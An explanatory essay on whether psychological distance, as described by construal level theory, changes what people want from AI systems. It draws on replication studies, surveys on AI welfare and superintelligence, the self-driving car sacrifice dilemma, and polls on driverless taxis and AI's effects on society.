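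Even these samples were too small to rule out small effects. A study with about 326 participants, the audit's average, has slightly less than an even chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.2. If all 20 true effects were that size, and success meant a statistically significant result, we would expect about nine successes, but the audit had one. Many of the true effects are therefore probably smaller than 0.2, and some may be zero.

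One success in 20 is also poor by the standards of social science. About half of the findings held up in a major replication project covering several disciplines (Dolan, *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, 2026).

The audit probably tested more than the first link, from distance to abstraction. Calderon and colleagues searched 844 articles on the theory that the 2015 meta-analysis had not covered, and only six contained experiments on how distance affects a direct measure of abstraction. A random sample of the literature should therefore consist mostly of studies about judgments, plans and choices. But many of these studies change the distance and record what people decide, so when one fails to replicate, the problem could be in the first link, the second, or both.

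### Distance and moral judgment

Many questions about what AI should do are moral ones, so it matters whether distance changes moral judgment. A survey might ask how wrong it would be for a medical AI to lie to a patient, with the lie set either this week or in 2056. According to construal level theory, people should judge the distant lie more harshly because they focus on the principle it breaks and give less thought to the patient's fear and the AI's reasons for lying.

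Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people's moral judgments were more extreme when the acts were further off in time. Agerström and Björklund found something similar in 2009. Their participants judged others who failed to act altruistically more harshly when the situation was in the distant future.

Gong and Medin then got the opposite result in 2012, with more extreme judgments of nearer acts. That result is easy to explain as well, since vivid details can make a harm more upsetting. Žeželj and Jokić tried to settle the matter in 2014 with larger studies and found no reliable difference between judgments of acts in the near and distant future. Their result for social distance agreed with that of Eyal, Liberman and Trope. But when they changed how abstractly people thought instead of changing the distance, abstract thinking made judgments less extreme, as Gong and Medin had found.

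Researchers from both sides of this dispute (Agerström, Žeželj and Jokić) later took part in the 78-lab project, but it did not test moral judgment. The older studies don't support a prediction in either direction, so if a survey found harsher judgments of AI in 2056, it would be a mistake to treat them as the expected result of distance.

### The predictions about AI after the replications

The new evidence most weakens the prediction that people will use more general terms when they say what they want from distant AI systems, because that prediction depends entirely on the first link. If people have the same information about a system tomorrow and a system next year, we should expect the generality of their terms to differ by about 0.1 standard deviations at most. People may still speak more vaguely about the AI of 2056 because they know less about it. The replications also compared dates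 only a year apart, so they don't show what happens over thirty years.

Two predictions that need both links also become much weaker. One is that principles will count for more when people choose between distant systems, and the other is that people's values will better predict their answers about distant systems. In the café example, the older estimate of the first link implied that 52% of people would prefer frank criticism from next year's assistant, compared with about 46% for tonight's. If we use the new adjusted estimate for time and keep the other assumptions, the difference is 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 standard deviations, and the share for tonight's assistant is just under 50%. A researcher would need nearly 14,000 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It could still matter to a developer with millions of ratings, but an ordinary opinion poll would miss it.

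Calderon and colleagues ask how such a small effect on abstraction could produce the large effects on behaviour that earlier studies reported. The behavioural effects may be inflated, as the audit suggests, or they may have causes unrelated to abstraction. For example, the students in Tel Aviv who put ease first for an immediate assignment may just have known how busy they were that week. Similarly, people might want a quick and convenient AI tool today because they have a deadline, which a researcher could test by asking whether they have one.

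The prediction that holds up best is that getting people to think about purposes will shift their judgments towards principles, because it needs only the second link, from abstract thinking to judgment. How abstractly people think is easy to change. When Calderon and colleagues asked people in a pretest to imagine events in more abstract or more concrete terms, scores on the Behavior Identification Form differed by d = 1.42, about 18 times the unadjusted effect of moving the same kinds of activity from tomorrow to next year. This also suggests that the form is sensitive enough to register a change in how people think.

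So the wording of a question about AI could affect the answers even if the date in the question hardly matters. The pretest doesn't establish this, because people who have just been told to think abstractly may choose the abstract description only to follow the instruction. It also measured how people describe everyday activities, not what they value. And in Žeželj and Jokić's study of moral judgment, abstract thinking did have an effect, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

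## Systems that are far off in time or only imagined

People often want stricter limits on a future superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything, than on the assistant they use today. These are different systems, so the gap doesn't show that distance changes people's judgment. Even when the system stays the same, answers can change with distance for reasons unrelated to construal level theory. Downsides may bother people less when they come later, and people choose differently when their answers have no consequences. People also fill in details that a question leaves out, which can greatly affect their answers. In one survey experiment with a scenario set in 2034, adding one sentence lowered support for an AI project by more than half a standard deviation.

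### Telling a viewpoint effect from a system effect

Suppose someone is happy for today's assistant to criticise café plans unsupervised, but wants officials to approve every major decision of a superintelligence that runs the banks. They may be applying one rule to both, that systems capable of more harm need tighter limits. If so, they would want the same limits on the superintelligence if it arrived tomorrow, and a developer who corrected their answer as a distortion caused by distance would discard a real preference.

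An ordinary poll can't separate the two effects. Imagine that people rate from 1 to 7 how strict the limits on an AI system should be. They give today's assistant 4.0 and a superintelligence in 2056 6.0. To split the difference of 2.0, researchers need at least one more group, which rates today's assistant as a product that will only become available later. If that group's average is 4.3, then

total difference = viewpoint effect + system effect = (4.3 − 4.0) + (6.0 − 4.3) = 0.3 + 1.7

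These numbers are invented. The split might also differ if distance matters more for powerful systems than for weak ones, so a full experiment would test every combination of distance and power.

An apparent system effect may have another explanation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that perceives or feels things from its own point of view. Among the public, 22% agreed that society should protect the welfare of AI systems without subjective experience for their own sake, and 43% agreed for systems with it. Among researchers, the figures were 12% and 46%. Neither question gave a date. Systems with subjective experience are more hypothetical, since the median member of the public saw only a 5% chance that one already existed.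 But they might also suffer, which is a much more obvious reason to protect them.

To show a viewpoint effect, a test has to change how distant a system seems and hold these things constant:

- what the system can do, how freely it acts and who controls it
- the safeguards and laws that apply to it
- how certain it is to arrive
- whom it affects, including whether respondents expect to be alive and using it
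- when the respondents' answers would take effect
- how general the wording is and how much detail it gives.

Long delays make it nearly impossible to study the effect of time alone. Few people would believe that a company will release today's assistant in 2056, and a 70-year-old may see a question about that year as one about other people. Shorter delays are more believable. Researchers could describe a finished assistant that will launch in the respondent's country either next week or next year. Some respondents would still expect it to improve in the meantime, so researchers should ask them what they assumed.

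How far off people think a system is can also depend on how they are asked. Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents how likely it was that AI with subjective experience would exist by certain years, and asked others in which year that likelihood would reach certain levels. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's answers. On average, the first group's curves implied a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2025, while the second group's implied 4%. For 2050, the averages were nearly the same, at 50% and 53%. Survey respondents who are asked only about "future AI" therefore have to assume a date, and they may not have a firm one in mind.

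### Costs that fall later

People sometimes feel they should do one thing but want to do another. They may think they should use less petrol, for instance, and still want to drive to work. Rogers and Bazerman studied such conflicts in *Future Lock-In* (2008) through four experiments on donations, public policy and self-improvement. People were more likely to choose what they felt they should when the choice would take effect in the distant future.

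A simple model shows how this could happen without any change in how abstractly people think:

support = M + D × (B − C)

M is the satisfaction of backing something that seems right, which people feel as soon as they answer. B and C are the policy's practical benefits and drawbacks for the respondent, which come only once it starts. D is the weight people give those practical effects. It is 1 if the policy starts now and gets smaller as the delay gets longer. Suppose M is 2, B is 3 and C is 6. If the policy starts now, support is 2 + (3 − 6) = −1, so the person opposes it. If it starts in a few years and D is 0.5, support is 2 + 0.5 × (3 − 6) = 0.5, so the same person supports it.

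This model is an illustration, not the one Rogers and Bazerman used. They thought construal level partly explained their results, because people think more abstractly about what they should do than about what they want. Their experiments come from the same period as many of the construal studies that later failed to replicate, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the basic idea depends only on the common tendency to care less about drawbacks that come later.

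A rule that assistants must check their facts before answering would make every reply slower. Someone might support the rule from 2030 onwards but object to it tonight. That would be a genuine viewpoint effect if they had the same assistant in mind both times. One explanation is that people mind an inconvenience less when it is further off. Another, from construal level theory, is that they pay more attention to the principle behind a distant rule. These explanations can be tested with a rule that doesn't inconvenience the respondent, such as one that slows down only the assistants that banks use internally. Delaying that rule should make it more popular if construal level theory is right, but not if distant inconvenience is the whole explanation.

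The date a rule starts is also different from the date a system arrives. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 66% of the public agreed that governments should regulate AI with subjective experience now, while 40% agreed that they should do so only once such systems exist or are about to. This preference for the earlier rule does not necessarily contradict Rogers and Bazerman's findings, because the second statement also rules out acting sooner, and most people would lose little if governments regulated a technology that may not exist yet. Among AI researchers, who might have to work under such rules, 41% supported regulating now and 38% supported waiting.

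### Answers that change nothing

Hypothetical bias is the difference between people's answers to hypothetical questions and their choices when the consequences are real. Economists have mostly studied it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 83 such comparisons from 28 studies, each of which used the same method for the hypothetical and real payments. In the median comparison, people said they would pay 1.35 times what they actually paid. Some ratios were much higher, but the median is well below the factor of two or three that many economists had assumed. The bias was smaller when people chose between options instead of naming a price.

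Suppose users said they would pay an average of $5.40 a month extra for an assistant that always shows its sources. If the median ratio applied to AI, a company should expect them to pay about $4. That would be a sizeable error for a business plan, but the answers would still be informative. The ratio should not be applied to ratings of principles, though, because there is no obvious way to convert "honesty is very important" into a real payment.

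"Hypothetical" has two meanings here. In construal level theory, it describes how unlikely or imaginary something is. In research on hypothetical bias, it means that nothing depends on the answer. A pollster's question about an assistant people can already use is hypothetical only in the second sense, because the assistant exists but the answer won't change it. Helping to write a constitution for a model that doesn't exist yet is hypothetical only in the first sense, because the answers may shape the model. The 78-lab replication project tested only the first sense and found almost no effect on abstraction.

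This limits what hypothetical bias can explain. If the same poll asks about superintelligence and about today's chatbots, neither answer has consequences for the respondent, so both may be biased without the bias creating a gap between them. Hypothetical bias is a better explanation when people tell a pollster that they want frank AI and then reward flattery in the product they use. For superintelligence, researchers can't yet measure the bias, because nobody can observe ordinary people making real choices about it. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that answers to their own survey may not match what people would do or how much they care about the issue compared with other issues.

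Researchers could use present-day assistants to test whether consequences change people's answers. They could ask everyone how blunt an assistant should be with them over the next month, and tell a random half that it will actually treat them that way. If that half asked for less bluntness, distance in time couldn't be the reason, since both groups were asked about the same month.

### Details the question leaves out

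A question about "AI" leaves people to decide which system to think of. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, cite a review of 14 American opinion surveys that cast doubt on whether the public has a single shared understanding of the technology. Palm and colleagues began by telling their own 1,330 respondents that AI is the ability of computers to learn and act like humans. That definition is still broad enough to cover both a spam filter and a robot soldier.

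The World Values Survey asks people in many countries an even broader question, whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. They point out that AI can stand for scientific progress, surveillance, job losses or an alternative to failing institutions. The best predictor of a favourable answer was general optimism about science and technology. They also sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. The share of favourable answers ranged from 49% to 62% across the groups, but most of the variation was between people in the same group.

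This pattern fits the idea that people who know little about a future system answer with their general feelings about technology. The pattern doesn't prove this, because the survey had no question about what respondents had in mind. One person could call AI good because they trust the government to control it, and another because they hope it will replace corrupt officials. A developer would learn little from their agreement about what future AI should be like.

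An experiment in Dreksler and colleagues' survey shows how much one missing detail can matter. Respondents imagined working at a tech company in 2034. In the scenario, they had used the company's largest AI model, talked to its engineers and done their own research, and had come to believe that the model might have subjective experience. A random third read nothing more. Another third read that the company had safeguards and norms to make negative or painful experiences less likely for the AI, and the rest read that the company had none. Everyone then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

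| What people read about safeguards | Researchers' average | Public's average | Researchers in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.04 | 54% | 42% |
| The company has them | 0.54 | 0.25 | 56% | 48% |
| The company has none | −0.60 | −0.70 | 22% | 21% |

Researchers supported the project almost as much when the scenario didn't mention safeguards as when it said the project had them. Compared with not mentioning safeguards, saying there were none lowered average support by 1.12 points among researchers (d ≈ 0.9) and 0.74 points among the public (d ≈ 0.6). The public was slightly more supportive when told the project had safeguards than when told nothing about them, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

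One explanation is that people who read nothing about safeguards assumed that a company would have some. We can work out how common this assumption would have to be. Suppose that everyone in this group imagined either a project with safeguards or one without, and answered like the people who had read about that kind of project. Let p be the share who imagined safeguards. For the public,

0.04 = p × 0.25 + (1 − p) × (−0.70)

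which gives p = 0.78. For the researchers, p is 0.98. So about four in five members of the public, and nearly all researchers, would have filled in the safeguards for themselves.

Another explanation, which the experiment can't rule out, is that people who read nothing about safeguards didn't think about the AI's suffering at all. They would then have overlooked a detail rather than filled one in. Both of the other versions raised the problem, one saying that nobody was dealing with it and the other offering reassurance. Asking respondents afterwards whether the company had safeguards, and what they thought these were for, could help tell the two explanations apart. Either way, the 54% of researchers who backed the project when safeguards weren't mentioned had not given a settled view on AI with subjective experience, since for many of them support evidently depended on a fact that the question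 left out.

The experiment did not test distance itself, because all three versions were set in 2034. But it shows why comparisons between near and distant systems easily go wrong. People can find out what safeguards today's assistant has, and they have often seen how it behaves. For a system ten years away, they have to guess. If they guess optimistically, distant systems will seem more acceptable. If they guess pessimistically, perhaps because they have just watched a film about killer robots, distant systems will seem less acceptable. An apparent viewpoint effect would then be a hidden system effect, because respondents would be imagining a different system as well as a different date.

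A missing detail can also make agreement look broader than it is. In the same survey, 85% of the public and 68% of researchers agreed that developers should put safeguards in place now against the harms and risks of AI with subjective experience. The statement didn't specify whether the harms were to people or to the AI, and Dreksler and colleagues say their results can't separate the two concerns. Someone who fears that AI will turn against people and someone who fears that chatbots are in pain could both agree with the statement but want very different safeguards.

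### An experiment with near and distant trips

The most direct way to look for a viewpoint effect would be to describe the same AI system to everyone and randomly vary when they are told it will arrive. Neither Dreksler and colleagues nor the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which has tracked American opinion on advanced AI since 2021, varied the date. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) explain in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that they didn't systematically vary the framing of the AIMS questions because the survey would have become too long. We therefore can't estimate the size of a viewpoint effect from either survey.

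Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Psychological Distance Influences User Preferences in Conversational versus Web Search*, randomly varied the distance of a task rather than of an AI system. They asked 128 Americans to plan a week's holiday abroad. Each person searched for food, nature and historic buildings, first with an ordinary web search and then with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, using a different destination each time. After each search they wrote a travel plan of at least 100 words, and at the end they said which tool they would choose for similar tasks. The participants were divided into eight groups of 16, with one near and one distant group for each of the four dimensions of psychological distance.

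| Distance | Near trip | Distant trip | Preferred the chatbot, near | Preferred the chatbot, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Next week | Next year | 56% | 88% |
| Space | A nearby country | A faraway country | 75% | 88% |
| Social | For a close friend | For a stranger on a forum | 75% | 81% |
| Likelihood | Plane tickets booked | Only a possibility | 75% | 94% |

Across all four dimensions, 70% preferred the chatbot for near trips and 88% for distant ones. Yang and colleagues had predicted this from construal level theory, expecting people planning a distant trip to want an overview, which chatbots are good at, and people planning a near one to want details.

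The apparently large difference for time is between nine of 16 people in one group and 14 of 16 in the other. If the date made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. The overall result is more convincing because it combines all 128 participants (p = 0.026).

Yang and colleagues also asked how useful, credible, enjoyable and easy to use each tool was. They mostly found significant differences between the tools for distant trips and none for near ones. This pattern alone doesn't establish an effect of distance, because two nearly equal differences can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Some of the gaps are still large. People planning a trip for next week rated the chatbot 0.4 points less useful than web search on a seven-point scale, while people planning one for next year rated it 1.3 points more useful.

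Everyone used web search first, so they had already practised the task when they tried the chatbot. This practice may have made the chatbot look better or worse overall. It could explain the gap between near and distant trips only if it helped more in one case than in the other, which is possible but unproven.

The result also has a practical explanation that doesn't require people to think more abstractly about a trip that is further away. Someone who leaves next week needs current prices, opening hours and train times, and a language model's training data may be out of date. That matters less to someone who might go next year and mostly needs ideas. One participant who preferred web search mentioned being able to see how recent the information was, and others liked being able to see photos and check sources. The most common reason for choosing the chatbot was that it took less work.

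The experiment is still useful to developers, because people in different groups wanted different things from the same assistant. A user who already has tickets may care more about sources than one who is daydreaming. But the AI system was never distant, and the participants were choosing a search tool, so we can't infer that people would want a different level of honesty from an assistant that launches next year.

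### Polls on superintelligence

In polls about the most advanced AI, many respondents support strict limits. Anthis and colleagues report that in the 2023 AIMS survey, 63% of American adults supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

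Some polls, such as Quinnipiac's in 2026, ask the same people about both present tools and future systems, so a gap between the answers can't be due to different kinds of people answering each question. But the questions are still about different systems, so someone can use a chatbot every day and want a ban on superintelligence without contradicting themselves.

There is some evidence that people are responding to what they think these systems would do. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses answers from 1,099 American adults in a supplement to the 2023 AIMS survey. People who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning certain advanced systems, even after the researchers controlled for education, income, politics and exposure to AI. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. These are only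 correlations, and people who already favour a ban may overstate the risks. But we would expect these results if views about limits depend on how dangerous the system seems.

The date may also be less remote to respondents than it sounds. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in only five years, so most people supported a ban on something the typical respondent expected by 2028. Some prominent forecasters now expect superintelligence within a few years too, so pollsters can no longer treat it as a stand-in for the distant future. It is still very different from today's assistants, and for now most people can only imagine it.

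Even similar questions about imagined systems can get very different answers. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, while 41% disagreed. A year earlier, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI in the AIMS survey. The surveys differed in their samples, wording and answer options, and opinion may have changed in between. "Sentient AI" may also make people think of a film villain, while a definition that mentions seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain may make them think of something closer to an animal. Since results can differ this much between two surveys about a barely familiar technology, a similar gap between near and distant AI isn't good evidence that distance caused it.

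Changes in survey answers over time are also hard to interpret. Anthis and colleagues kept the main AIMS questions fairly abstract and avoided naming products, so that the same questions would still make sense when repeated years or decades later. But the AI that people know keeps changing, so "AI" refers to very different systems in a 2021 survey and a 2026 one. If support for limits rises between two surveys, people may have become more cautious, or they may be applying the same standards to more powerful AI.

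## AI for oneself and AI for other people

People often want different things from AI depending on whether it affects them or other people. In a set of American studies from 2015, most participants thought a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, but they were reluctant to buy such a car. In 2026, more Americans expected AI to be bad for society than expected it to be bad for them personally. Self-interest explains the answers about cars better than psychological distance does. The 2026 gap needn't come from distance either, because people could be right to expect AI to harm society more than it harms them.

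Social distance can also mean how alien the AI itself seems compared with a human, which is separate from how close the respondent is to the people affected. For example, a familiar phone assistant may advise a stranger about a café, while a surgical robot that seems completely alien may operate on the respondent.

### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of Americans about crashes in which a self-driving car can't avoid killing someone. They paid each participant 25 cents and excluded the roughly 10% who failed a simple attention check.

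In the first survey (182 people), 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize casualties), and the median answer was 85. Fewer participants (67%) expected cars to actually be programmed to minimize casualties.

The second survey (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

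In the third study (259 people), participants imagined being in the car themselves, in some versions with a family member. The relative's presence made the sacrifice seem less moral, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale. Participants then rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and their relative.

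The fourth survey (267 people) compared what participants wanted from their own cars with what they wanted from other people's. Participants divided 100 points between several algorithms three times, based on how moral each algorithm was, how comfortable they were with other cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car with it. An algorithm that would kill the car's own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for purchase. An algorithm that would swerve into one pedestrian to save ten got many points on all three, so participants were willing to buy a car that would kill one person to save ten if that person was not a passenger.

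The last two surveys asked about legally enforcing the sacrifice. In the fifth (376 people), participants supported enforcement more for algorithms than for human drivers, but their average agreement was only about 40 out of 100 even when the algorithm would save ten lives. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of considering buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the spread of cars that crash less often.

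### Why people praise cars they don't want to buy

The simplest explanation is self-interest. People can believe that a sacrifice would be right and still not want to make it. Many feel this way about giving away most of their income.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to leave the sacrifice to others. Suppose that each of these crashes involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and that you are equally likely to be any of the eleven. Your chance of dying in such a crash is 1/11 (9%) if all cars minimize casualties and 10/11 (91%) if all cars protect their passengers. But whatever other people buy, a protective car saves you whenever you are the passenger. So everyone has a reason to buy one, even though everyone would be safer if all cars minimized casualties.

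If participants had seen it this way, they should have welcomed a law that bound everybody, but they didn't. They may have distrusted the government, or expected to spend far more time in cars than on foot. The survey's instruction to picture themselves in the car may also have led them to think only as passengers. The calculation above assumes you don't know which role you will have, an idea that *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (2023) applies to the same dilemma. Whether AI should follow such impartial reasoning is a separate question.

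Construal level theory offers another explanation. Other people's cars are socially distant, so people think about the principle of saving lives, whereas their own car makes them think of the crash in detail. The third survey counts against this. Participants imagined themselves and their relatives in the car, which is about as socially close as a scenario can get, and still rated the sacrifice as moral. Their answers changed much more when they were asked what they would buy instead of what was right. The 78-lab replication project also found practically no effect of social distance on abstraction after adjusting for how pleasant the answers sounded.

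Later experiments support the self-interest explanation more directly. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, participants took the view of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The action they preferred depended strongly on their role. They tended to protect themselves, but became more willing to minimize casualties as more lives were at stake. Passengers and pedestrians are equally close to the crash, so distance can't explain why their preferences differed. The same paper cites a study by Liu and Liu, whose participants were more willing to pay extra for cars that protect their passengers than for cars that minimize casualties.

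The gap may also depend on how the questions are asked. According to *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Martin and colleagues suggested that the gap might disappear if people explicitly considered both the passenger's and the pedestrian's position. A commentary on the original studies, also titled *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed asking people how willing they would be to buy each kind of car and to have others buy it. Using the same wording for both is sensible, because "is it moral?" and "would you buy it?" differ in more than whose car it is.

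The lesson for developers is that a gap between people's answers about themselves and their answers about others can reflect a real conflict of interest. The car is the same in both cases, so a difference between systems can't explain the gap. But respondents have much more to lose when the question is about themselves, so the gap could exist even if distance had no influence on how people think.

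### Are these dilemmas too rare to matter?

Some critics want researchers to give up these dilemmas. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) cites a paper whose title calls for moving from "driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests". Bonnefon and colleagues concede that crashes posing these dilemmas may be extremely rare, but reply that a few are bound to happen with millions of cars on the road, that programmers need a rule in any case, and that the crashes would attract wide public attention because they are so emotional.

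These replies show that cars need some rule, but they don't show that answers to the dilemmas tell us which one. In the surveys, respondents knew exactly who would die. A real car mostly distributes small risks, for instance when it gives a cyclist more room by moving closer to an oncoming lorry. The interests of passengers and other road users also conflict in these common choices, but someone who refuses to die for ten strangers might accept a tiny extra risk to protect one cyclist.

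The purchase ratings are also hard to take at face value because such crashes are rare. Participants rated the car after imagining that it would kill them and perhaps a relative. An ordinary buyer would also think about price and how often the car crashes, and might never consider the algorithm. Bonnefon and colleagues say that their results reflect public feeling at the very beginning of a new issue and may not last.

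### People who have ridden in driverless cars

Americans can now ride in driverless taxis in several cities, so pollsters can compare people who have ridden in one with people who can only imagine it. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5% of people who had never ridden in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Only 5% of respondents were riders, so the 40% figure is based on roughly 250 people.

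In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala found a similar gap in a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. Nearly 72% of past riders said they would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of other people. These percentages are higher than Bishop's partly because they include people who were only "somewhat comfortable". The share of people who have ridden also differs between the surveys, at 5% and 7%. One reason may be the wording, since Pew Research Center (2026) asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", and someone who had tried it once might say no.

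Riding may make people more comfortable, but comfortable people are also more likely to ride. In Batur and Pendyala's figures, about 20% of people who are comfortable riding alone have taken a ride, compared with about 2.6% of everyone else. If riding changed nobody's mind, comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely to try it. That is plausible, since people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college or an associate degree. To measure the effect of riding itself, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after their first ride, or offer free rides at random.

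Three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control of a driverless car if something went wrong, and the same share thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable, but the two groups were equally likely to want these safeguards. In this case, at least, someone who wants to know which safeguards people want could ask either group.

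There is also little sign of a gap between what people want for themselves and what they want for others when nobody has to be sacrificed. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 Americans, 32% said they would want to ride in a driverless car and another 4% already had, while 31% supported allowing driverless taxis in their city or town. Similar shares felt safe as a passenger in a driverless car (29%), as a pedestrian near one (27%) and as a driver near one (31%). This is only a rough test, because taxis in someone's own town affect them too.

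YouGov also asked about the distant future. Only 7% thought riding in a driverless car was currently safer than riding in a car driven by an average person, but 30% thought it would be in 50 years. Much of this change is probably a system effect, since 51% expected driverless cars to be safer in 50 years than they are now.

Expecting other people to use a technology is also different from wanting them to. The Miami Herald reports on a Gallup poll in which almost two thirds of Americans expected driverless cars to be common within ten years, although Americans in general weren't keen to own or lease one. Gizmodo covered the same poll in *Most Americans believe driverless cars are coming for everyone else*. People who predict that others will buy these cars haven't said that others should, although the headline makes this sound like the old dilemma, in which people want others to buy cars they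 wouldn't buy themselves.

### AI's effect on society and on one's own life

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 survey in which Pew asked the same people two almost identical questions. The first was what "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society" would be over the next 20 years, and the second replaced "on society" with "on you, personally".

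| Answer | On society | On you, personally |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 4% | 6% |
| Somewhat positive | 12% | 17% |
| Equally positive and negative | 31% | 27% |
| Somewhat negative | 20% | 19% |
| Very negative | 20% | 12% |
| Not sure | 13% | 19% |

In total, 40% expected a negative effect on society and 31% a negative effect on themselves. If we score the answers from −2 to 2 and leave out people who weren't sure, the averages are −0.46 for society and −0.17 for themselves, an effect size of about d = 0.25. Both questions cover the same 20 years, so distance in time can't explain the difference.

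Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found a similar pattern in a survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries. It asked whether generative AI would make their own lives, and society, better or worse. Optimists outnumbered pessimists about their own lives in four countries, but there were significantly more pessimists than optimists about society in three, including the United States.

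These answers can be consistent, even though society is made up of individuals. For example, a retired accountant can expect AI to be a useful assistant for her and to put younger accountants out of work. If everyone in the Pew survey is right about their own future, AI will harm 31% of people and help 23%. If the harms and benefits are also equally large, the overall effect will be negative, and everyone, including the people AI helps, should say that it will be bad for society.

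Questions about "society" also cover different uses of AI. In the Reuters Institute survey, people were optimistic about its use in healthcare, science and search engines. Pessimists outnumbered optimists only for news media, governments, and politicians and political parties. The Institute suggests that worries about political uses probably explain some of the pessimism about society. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that attitudes depend heavily on how AI is used, with more support for medical diagnosis than for surveillance. If "you" makes people think of their chatbot and "society" makes them think of surveillance, part of the gap comes from people judging different systems.

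People might also be more hopeful about their own lives because they know more about them, but this is probably not the main reason. Gottfried and colleagues found that 61% of chatbot users say chatbots help their productivity and only 9% say they hurt it. Greater knowledge should make people surer about AI's effect on themselves than on society, but 19% were unsure about its effect on themselves and 13% about its effect on society. In the Reuters Institute survey, about half said AI would make their own life neither better nor worse, or that they didn't know, while a third said the same about society.

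Media coverage fits this pattern better, because people can find opinions in the news about what AI will do to the country, but not to them personally. The Reuters Institute thinks people rely partly on the news and popular culture to judge how institutions use AI, since they have little experience of it. In the United States, the share who expected AI to make society worse rose by 7 percentage points in a year. This could be due to coverage, but the survey doesn't rule out that people had seen more of AI's effects for themselves.

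Social distance could still contribute, but neither survey can isolate it. A better comparison would ask about the same effect in both questions, such as whether AI will make it harder to find a job, for you or for other people in your line of work. If people were still gloomier about others, the gap could not be due to their thinking of elections for one question and their chatbot for the other.

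### How distant the AI itself seems

Two papers on how people perceive AI seem to contradict each other. Kim and Duhachek (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, argue that people think of artificial agents concretely, focusing on how a machine does things and not why, because they assume it has no goals of its own. Across several studies with 1,668 participants in total, they found that messages from artificial agents were more persuasive when concrete.

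Boston University's *Artificial intelligence and persuasion* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants read a website about sunscreen that featured either a human doctor or IBM's Watson, an AI system. The advice was either concrete ("Apply sunscreen 30 minutes before going out") or about the purpose of sunscreen ("Using sunscreen means healthy skin"). Participants who got their advice from Watson were more likely to say they would use sunscreen if the advice was concrete. The kind of advice made no difference when it came from the human doctor.

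Kirshner (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Psychological Distance and Algorithm Aversion*. In a set of studies with 266 participants, people saw algorithms as more abstract and more distant than human advisers.

Kim and Duhachek and Kirshner can both be right because people can perceive an adviser differently from its advice. Someone may find the tax office remote and mysterious, yet receive a letter from it with a concrete instruction, such as to enter a number in box 12. Kim and Duhachek studied how people respond to what an artificial agent tells them. Kirshner also asked how people see the algorithm itself, and found that algorithms seemed abstract and distant even when people perceived their outputs concretely.

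This solution poses a problem for construal level theory because it implies that a distant adviser can give advice that people think of concretely. Researchers therefore have to specify whether a prediction is about the system or its output. The sunscreen result can also be explained without construal. People may not care what Watson says about the value of healthy skin because it has no skin.

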